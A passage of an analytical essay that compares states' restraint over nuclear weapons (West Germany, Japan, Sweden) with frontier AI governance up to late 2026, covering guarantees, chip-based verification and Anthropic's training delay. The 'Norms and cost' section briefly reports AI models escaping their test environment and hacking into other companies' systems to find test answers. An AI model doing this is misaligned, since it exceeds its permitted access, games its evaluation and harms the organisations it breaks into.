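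That count shows that protection often fails to prevent interest in a bomb. It does not show that protection has no effect, because the United States tended to protect countries that were in danger and so had more reason to want a bomb. Statistical studies comparing protected and unprotected countries have produced mixed results, according to Lanoszka.

Gerzhoy would expect West Germany to show interest in the bomb despite the guarantee, then retreat under American pressure. The first part fits well, and there is also good evidence of pressure. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, American officials objected strongly, and the West German parliament added a preamble affirming the country's ties to NATO. West Germany joined the partial test ban that August. But the joint bomb project had ended five years earlier, so American pressure in the 1960s can at most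 explain why West Germany did not start again.

Miller finds Gerzhoy's case convincing but asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation, yet his own evidence suggests that West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, even though the troops were still there. Miller also asks why an ally would start a programme if it could foresee the threat. He suggests that West Germany may not have foreseen it, because the United States did not have a credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

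Lanoszka raises a more basic objection, asking how a threat to abandon an ally can make it give up the bomb if fear of abandonment made it want one. He argues that troops stationed in the ally's country do most to keep it from wanting a bomb, because they can fight and an attack on them would draw their own country into the war. An ally's interest grows when it expects a large withdrawal that it did not agree to. Once it has started a programme, threats to leave may make its fear worse, and the protector does better to threaten the ally's trade, credit or supply of nuclear technology.

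The events of 1956 support his view of how interest in the bomb begins. Adenauer had put up with American talk of relying on nuclear weapons, but a report of troop cuts alarmed him. The link to the bomb project is less certain, because the project began more than a year later. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and shown that its missiles could soon reach American cities. This gave Europeans another reason to doubt that Americans would risk a nuclear war for them.

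His objection to threats is weaker, because building a bomb takes years and an ally that lost its protector would be vulnerable during that time. West Germany had the Soviet army on its border, so it could fear abandonment and still give in when threatened with it. Seeking a bomb could also provoke the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons.

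West Germany also offers little support for Lanoszka's claim about economic pressure. He finds that American officials had trouble using their economic power even to make West Germany cover the cost of American troops. His better example is South Korea, which Washington got to cancel a weapons programme in the 1970s, partly because South Korea depended on American civilian support, although it kept violating safeguards into the early 1980s.

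Lanoszka attributes West Germany's decisions on the treaty mainly to domestic politics. The timing in 1969 supports this view, since the government had changed and the American guarantee had not. But a change of government cannot explain why West Germany had no bomb in the previous 11 years, when politicians who disliked the treaty were mostly in power. American pressure, Soviet hostility and the loss of the French partner together seem to explain those years better.

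Part of the disagreement is about how seriously West Germany pursued the bomb. Gerzhoy describes a pursuit that lasted from 1954 to 1969. Lanoszka doubts that West Germany intended to acquire one, and thinks its leaders sometimes exploited American fears. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, explains why exploiting those fears could work. A protector that reassures an ally gives up some bargaining power, because the ally no longer fears being abandoned. The United States still reassured allies that had other options, including a bomb. On this view, latency was useful to West Germany even without a weapon, because it gave Washington a reason to keep its troops there.

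### Japan

Japan was protected by the sea and depended less on American ground troops than West Germany did. Lanoszka finds little Japanese interest in nuclear weapons until China's first test in October 1964. Eisaku Satō became prime minister in November, and in December he told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other side had them. In January 1965, President Johnson assured him that Japan could rely on the American deterrent. This exchange fits the reassurance account better than anything in the West German record.

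In December 1967 Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. These three non-nuclear principles are a policy rather than a law, although the lower house endorsed them in a resolution in 1971. Satō soon presented them as part of a wider policy that included relying on American nuclear protection. In 1969 he privately told the American ambassador that the principles were nonsense, but he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974 partly because of them.

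Japanese governments did not fully keep the third principle. The 1960 security treaty and accompanying notes required the United States to consult Japan before bringing in nuclear weapons. American officials took this to cover weapons based on land but not those on visiting ships, and in 1963 they explained this interpretation to Japan's foreign minister, who did not contest it. Later governments told the public that, since the United States had never asked to consult, no nuclear weapons had entered Japan. In 2010 a panel appointed by the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, concluded that there had been a tacit understanding to let in ships carrying nuclear weapons. Satō also signed a secret minute with President Nixon in 1969 that would allow American nuclear weapons back into Okinawa in an emergency.

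While Satō was announcing the principles, academics commissioned by his cabinet's research office were studying whether Japan should build a bomb. They reported in two parts, in 1968 and 1970, and the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994. The first part found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs, though it still lacked a reprocessing plant, and that a full arsenal with missiles would be much harder to build. The second part advised against building a bomb because it would alarm Japan's neighbours, isolate the country diplomatically and meet public opposition. It also concluded that a bomb would not make Japan safe, because a handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy the few cities that held so much of its population and industry.

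These reasons are mostly practical. The academics treated public opposition as an obstacle for any government, but did not base their case on the view that the bomb was wrong. Their argument about cities resembles the Swedish leaders' worry about becoming a target.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party did not want to give up the option of a bomb, and the government wanted inspections no stricter than those in Western Europe. Lanoszka attributes the ratification to domestic politics and a safeguards agreement that met this demand. He also notes that the Ford administration pressed Japan less than it could have.

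The treaty allowed Japan to keep its route to fissile material. Japan had made centrifuges for enriching uranium a national priority, and it was building a reprocessing plant at Tokai. In 1977 President Carter tried to stop the plant from operating. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin, which gave the United States considerable technological leverage of the kind Lanoszka recommends. But the United States chose not to use it fully because it also wanted good relations with an ally, and after months of negotiation Carter let the plant start.

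Japan's government reported that the country owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. About 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. At Healey's rate of ten kilograms a bomb, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 860 bombs. It is under international safeguards, and most of it comes from power reactors, which makes it less convenient for weapons but still usable.

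Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to hedging. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, described Japan in a 2002 article as the clearest example of hedging. His best evidence is a 1969 Japanese foreign ministry paper, which said that Japan would not have nuclear weapons for the time being but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Maria Rost Rublee stresses the norm against nuclear weapons that grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On her account, Japanese leaders faced a public that would not accept a bomb, and over time many of those leaders came to share that view.

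Japan's plutonium stock could have built up under a government that wanted to hedge or one that was merely stuck with a failing energy policy. Japan planned to burn the plutonium in reactors, and the stock grew because those plans fell years behind, especially after the Fukushima accident of 2011 shut the country's reactors. The 1969 paper is better evidence of hedging, but it shows only what some officials wanted at the time. Satō's career suggests that both views are partly right. He had no personal objection to a bomb, but he adopted the principles because the public demanded something like them, and they have constrained governments ever since.

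### The debates of 2026

Japan's dispute is now about the third principle. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported on 10 November that Sanae Takaichi's government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency but otherwise leave the three principles unchanged. The government planned to decide by the end of the year, when it was due to revise its three main security documents.

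The exception would draw on Okada's 2010 statement to parliament that Japan might one day be unable to ensure its security without letting an American ship carrying nuclear weapons make a temporary port call. He said the government of the day would then have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain its decision to the public. Writing this into policy would openly permit roughly what earlier governments had accepted in secret.

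The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s, but it is now developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, which has made the question more practical. *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun, says that Washington expects to deploy the missile after 2032 and that submarines carrying it could call at the American base in Yokosuka. Such visits might do more to reassure Japan than to deter its adversaries. Lanoszka cites a study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, which found that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory does not strengthen deterrence.

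Opposition to the change suggests that the norm still has force. On 6 December the Liberal Democrats' policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on television that the exception had not been ruled out, and a Communist politician called it absolutely unacceptable. *Senior Japanese opposition figures stress the three non-nuclear principles* (Lin, 2026), a Chinese state television report, says that local assemblies sent parliament's upper house nearly 300 statements supporting the principles in about a year, far more than before. China has an interest in publicising this opposition. In any case, the proposal would keep the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons, and an American submarine in Yokosuka would not give Japan its own weapon.

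Germany's debate is about who should protect it. France announced in March 2026 that it would extend its nuclear protection to other European countries, and it set up a joint steering group with Germany. By July nine countries had joined the French scheme (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, 2026). A nuclear-capable French Rafale jet visited a German air base that month, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise. Merz said that earlier German leaders had refused such offers but that "the world we live in today requires new answers" (South China Morning Post, *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences*, 2026).

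This is a considerable change from only a few years earlier, when the political scientist Catherine Kelleher wrote in her foreword to Kühn's *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2024) that just a minority of Germans favoured a French-led European deterrent in case the Americans left. Doubts about American protection have again made Germany look for alternatives, as Lanoszka would expect, but this time it has turned to France as a second protector while remaining in NATO's nuclear sharing. The US government seems not to object. Höller (2026), in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, interpreted a senior Pentagon official's comments in March as tacit American backing.

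None of this would give Germany a bomb. In August, ntv's *Bundesregierung lehnt Finanzierung von Atomwaffen ab* (2026) reported that the government had denied considering a financial contribution to nuclear weapons sites in France or Britain. In the 1990 treaty that opened the way to reunification, Germany renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons, without the territorial limit of its 1954 pledge. It has also lost much of its latency. It stopped reprocessing around the time of reunification and closed its last power reactors in 2023, though it still has an enrichment plant at Gronau. The French offer leaves Germany with a problem Adenauer would have recognised, because the French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

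## 2022 to 2026: what the cases are said to show about AI

People now say about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, what Healey said about the bomb in 1960. Companies and governments are in an AI race, in which each wants to build more capable systems first and fears falling behind. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer in making the general claim that "technology happens because it is possible". An obvious reply is that some countries could have built a bomb and did not.

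### The argument from restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, made this reply in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He listed technologies that governments, companies or inventors had delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. By his count, states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, and because people easily assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. The nuclear cases are better evidence of restraint than most of his list because, after 1945, everyone knew the bomb worked.

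Carl Robichaud drew a similar lesson in his 2023 essay for Asterisk: "The possible is not inevitable." He writes that most countries able to build a bomb weighed the costs and benefits, decided against it and kept to that decision. Neither writer expects restraint over AI to be easy, and Maas describes it as a backup strategy.

Their argument is still a fairly small part of the writing on nuclear weapons and AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI and sorted them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about the countries that chose not to build the bomb.

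### How often states held back

Ten states have built a bomb, counting South Africa and the nine that have one now. If 31 to 38 states considered building one, 26 to 32 per cent did so.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as considering a bomb. Japan's cabinet research office commissioned a study that advised against one, and Canada may never have had a weapons programme. Robichaud also gives a narrower count of a dozen countries that "seriously considered or pursued" the bomb from the 1950s on. If that dozen includes the seven states that built one after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the share that succeeded rises to 58 per cent. Undiscovered cases would lower that share. The Japanese study stayed secret for more than 20 years, and other governments may have considered a bomb and dropped the idea without leaving a public record.

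To test whether states build whatever they can, it is better to count all the states that were able to build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one. Robichaud says that two dozen countries keep some nuclear latency today. Adding the nine nuclear-armed states makes 33, of which 27 per cent have the bomb. This figure is rough, because a latent state may be anywhere from a few months to many years away from a bomb, but it suggests that ability alone is a poor predictor of whether a state will build one.

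The same figure is less reassuring about AI if a single builder is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Real decisions influence each other, so the true number would differ, but it can still be likely that somebody builds even when each company is likely to hold back.

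The base rate is also little evidence of how the leaders in a race behave. The United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb, and Robichaud notes that they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Japan were deciding whether to follow. They knew what the bomb did, and most of them could expect some protection from a country that had it. A company at the frontier of AI is in a position more like that of the United States in 1945 than that of Sweden in 1960.

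Maas gives some examples of leading states holding back. The United States never built the ten-gigaton bombs that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, each about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. But these countries already had other weapons that could serve much the same purpose. The examples suggest that a leader in AI might give up one especially dangerous kind of system more readily than its lead.

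### Guarantees

American protection gave some countries a way to be safe without their own bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI may be access to an ally's models, which turned out to be unreliable for Europe in the summer of 2026. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how the American company Anthropic gave European organisations and NATO access on 2 June to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The stated reason proved exaggerated, and the department lifted the order on 1 July.

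This arrangement resembles nuclear sharing more than a nuclear umbrella, because the ally uses the capability directly but needs another government's permission. Access is also much easier to withdraw than an army. Adenauer started looking for alternatives after a newspaper reported that American troops might leave, whereas the Europeans actually lost their access.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to pool their chips, energy, data and researchers and build frontier models together. West Germany's short-lived project with France and Italy was a response to similar doubts. The proposal has a different purpose, which is to give members a say in how models are trained and tested, something access alone does not give them. But it would add another frontier developer, so if AI follows the nuclear pattern here, unreliable protection will lead to more building.

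*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a US promise to adversaries not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, even if it could easily do so. Unlike a nuclear umbrella, this promise would protect a rival from the country making it. Its main aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a war to stop the United States from getting that far ahead. It might also slow the race, because governments that feel threatened may develop AI recklessly to keep up.

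The promise is hard to make believable. One method is to "tie hands", which means arranging to suffer a penalty for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation. This works only if the penalty is larger than what the country would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest point out that a country with overwhelming power might gain so much that any penalty set today would be trivial by comparison. Its intentions could also change, because governments change and the same leaders may want more once they can have it. Adenauer's view of his own 1954 promise suggests that this worry is realistic.

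They think the promise could still help if rivals are unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, or whether the United States would abuse it. In that case, the promise would only have to make rivals somewhat less afraid. This seems right, although it means the promise works best when the danger looks least certain and would be under most strain if the United States did pull far ahead.

### A treaty with checks

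Inspectors can check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty by tracking fissile material, which every nuclear bomb requires. Robichaud suggested in 2023 that computing power could play the same role for AI. Outsiders can locate the large clusters of chips needed to train a frontier model, but they can't easily tell what the chips are being used for.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which each AI chip would carry an additional processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and limit what it could do. An international body would supervise production, keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and take apart randomly chosen chips. Examining one in every thousand would give it a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Two rival blocs could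 each make a processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed.

The register is meant to deal with undeclared sites, which nuclear inspectors failed to detect in Iraq. Copying is harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that someone might need to tamper with only one device to extract a powerful model, and a stolen model can be copied with almost no effort, whereas making more bombs requires more plutonium.

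Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. A handful of companies dominate chip production for now, but Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up, and better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. This is a good argument against relying on chip controls forever, but a weaker one against using them to gain time, which Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can do. Controls on fissile material did not stop Pakistan or North Korea permanently either. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who concluded that verifying AI agreements might become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments prepared the methods early and concentrated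 on chips.

The agreement that American companies have made is far more modest. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Unlike the NPT, which bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, the accord does not rule out any model. No foreign government or company signed it.

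Robichaud would advise against despair over weak early rules. He compares the NPT in its first years to "a white picket fence" and says it took three decades and several shocks to become stronger. After India's explosion in 1974, the main nuclear exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the bomb spread slowly enough to allow three decades for strengthening the treaty. By contrast, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

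### Norms and cost

The norm against nuclear weapons developed after people saw what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has had no comparable disaster, though it has had warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then reviewed its old tests and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems. Under the accord, companies should prevent this, but so far these incidents have not made it disreputable to build frontier AI.

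But Swedish opinion turned against a bomb only after years of public argument, so Hiroshima was not enough by itself. The lack of an AI disaster may therefore matter less than Robichaud implies, and the lack of strong organised opposition may matter more.

A norm also needs a line that people can recognise. Building a bomb crosses such a line, but AI models improve gradually. Robichaud hoped for norms of caution around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei points out that this too is a matter of degree, from routine help with code to models that design their successors without human involvement. He proposes a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones, which would at least set a definite limit.

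Of the motives for restraint, cost applies least well to AI. Maas warned that several features that made past restraint easier are missing or weaker in AI. Abandoned technologies often took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. A single institution often controlled them, and the public sometimes disliked them. A Swedish bomb would never have earned any money, whereas AI companies can sell each generation of models and use the sales to attract funding for the next. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

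One economic lesson from Sweden might apply to AI. Cheap American fuel drew the country's civilian nuclear industry towards reactors that were less useful for making a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn think that cheaper open models, which anyone can download, may become good enough for most business and military purposes, which would give states less reason to stockpile advanced chips. They present this as a problem for anyone trying to control the spread of AI, but it could also weaken the commercial case for developing more capable models, if customers stopped paying extra for them.

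### A general-purpose technology built by companies

The broadest objection to the comparison is that AI has too many uses. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the bomb is the most important use of nuclear technology in relations between states. AI is useful throughout the economy, and most of its military uses are not weapons. They also argue that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is.

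This matters for restraint because Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its reactors, and the NPT relies on the same separation between civilian and military uses. With AI, the same model may be both useful and dangerous. European organisations wanted Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software, but others could use the same ability to attack it. A state that gave up frontier AI would therefore lose large civilian benefits as well as a weapon.

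AI also differs from the bomb in who decides whether a project goes ahead. Governments paid for work on a bomb, while private investors pay for much of frontier AI. The Swiss government only had to decline to fund a bomb project, but a government would have to intervene to stop a privately funded AI project. Governments still have power over AI companies, as the Department of Commerce showed in June.

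Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage and so make AI more like the bomb. In June 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of their case is therefore about AI as an ordinary industry, and it is a weaker response to people who worry about a race to superintelligence.

Hatz replies to this kind of objection that people can learn from the differences between the things an analogy compares. Her example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Anyone drafting an AI agreement can learn from that without believing that AI is like uranium. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

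Her reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, which can offer warnings about AI even if the two technologies differ greatly. But it does not justify using the share of states that gave up the bomb to predict what will happen with AI. That base rate would apply only if AI resembled nuclear weapons in the ways that led states to give them up, and it differs from them in cost and civilian use.

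### Who is able to hold back

Restraint requires the ability to build, which most countries lack for frontier AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that Sweden cannot build frontier models on its own, because the chips, talent and data are concentrated in the United States and China. Europe as a whole has about a tenth of the American computing power for AI. Sweden's lack of a frontier model is therefore not a case of restraint, unlike its decision not to build a bomb.

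The distinction could become less clear, because new methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. A group of countries might together acquire something like the latency that Sweden once had alone. Developers have not yet shown that the most attractive of these methods work at the scale of the largest models. For now, the decisions that could count as restraint belong mainly to a few companies and the American and Chinese governments.

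### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic made one such decision in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

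The company held back in other ways too. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

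*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research had not stopped and would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic also kept selling its existing models.

| | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation | postponed | at least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | paused | until misuse filters improve |
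| Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | delayed | 14 days per model |
| Smaller-scale research | continued | no pause |
| Sale of existing models | continued | no pause |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponed training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. In the group's model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. These estimates are uncertain, but they make sense because a company that keeps doing research can start its next training run with better methods.

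The delay looks like nuclear hedging in that Anthropic kept its route open and went on shortening it, as Sweden did with its protection research. But unlike a hedging state, Anthropic had already decided to build, and for now it has changed only the date. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Like the Swiss condition for arming, this makes restraint depend on what others do. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

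Outsiders also struggle to tell what kind of delay this is, just as the CIA struggled to read India's intentions. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training in the meantime. Another said the transfer of researchers was a real sacrifice. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and they may be able to settle the question, but no inspector has a legal right to investigate it.

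Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would slow the whole industry, and he says Anthropic will extend its own delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. Erlander's postponement of Sweden's decision was also meant to be temporary, and it gave opponents of the bomb time to organise.
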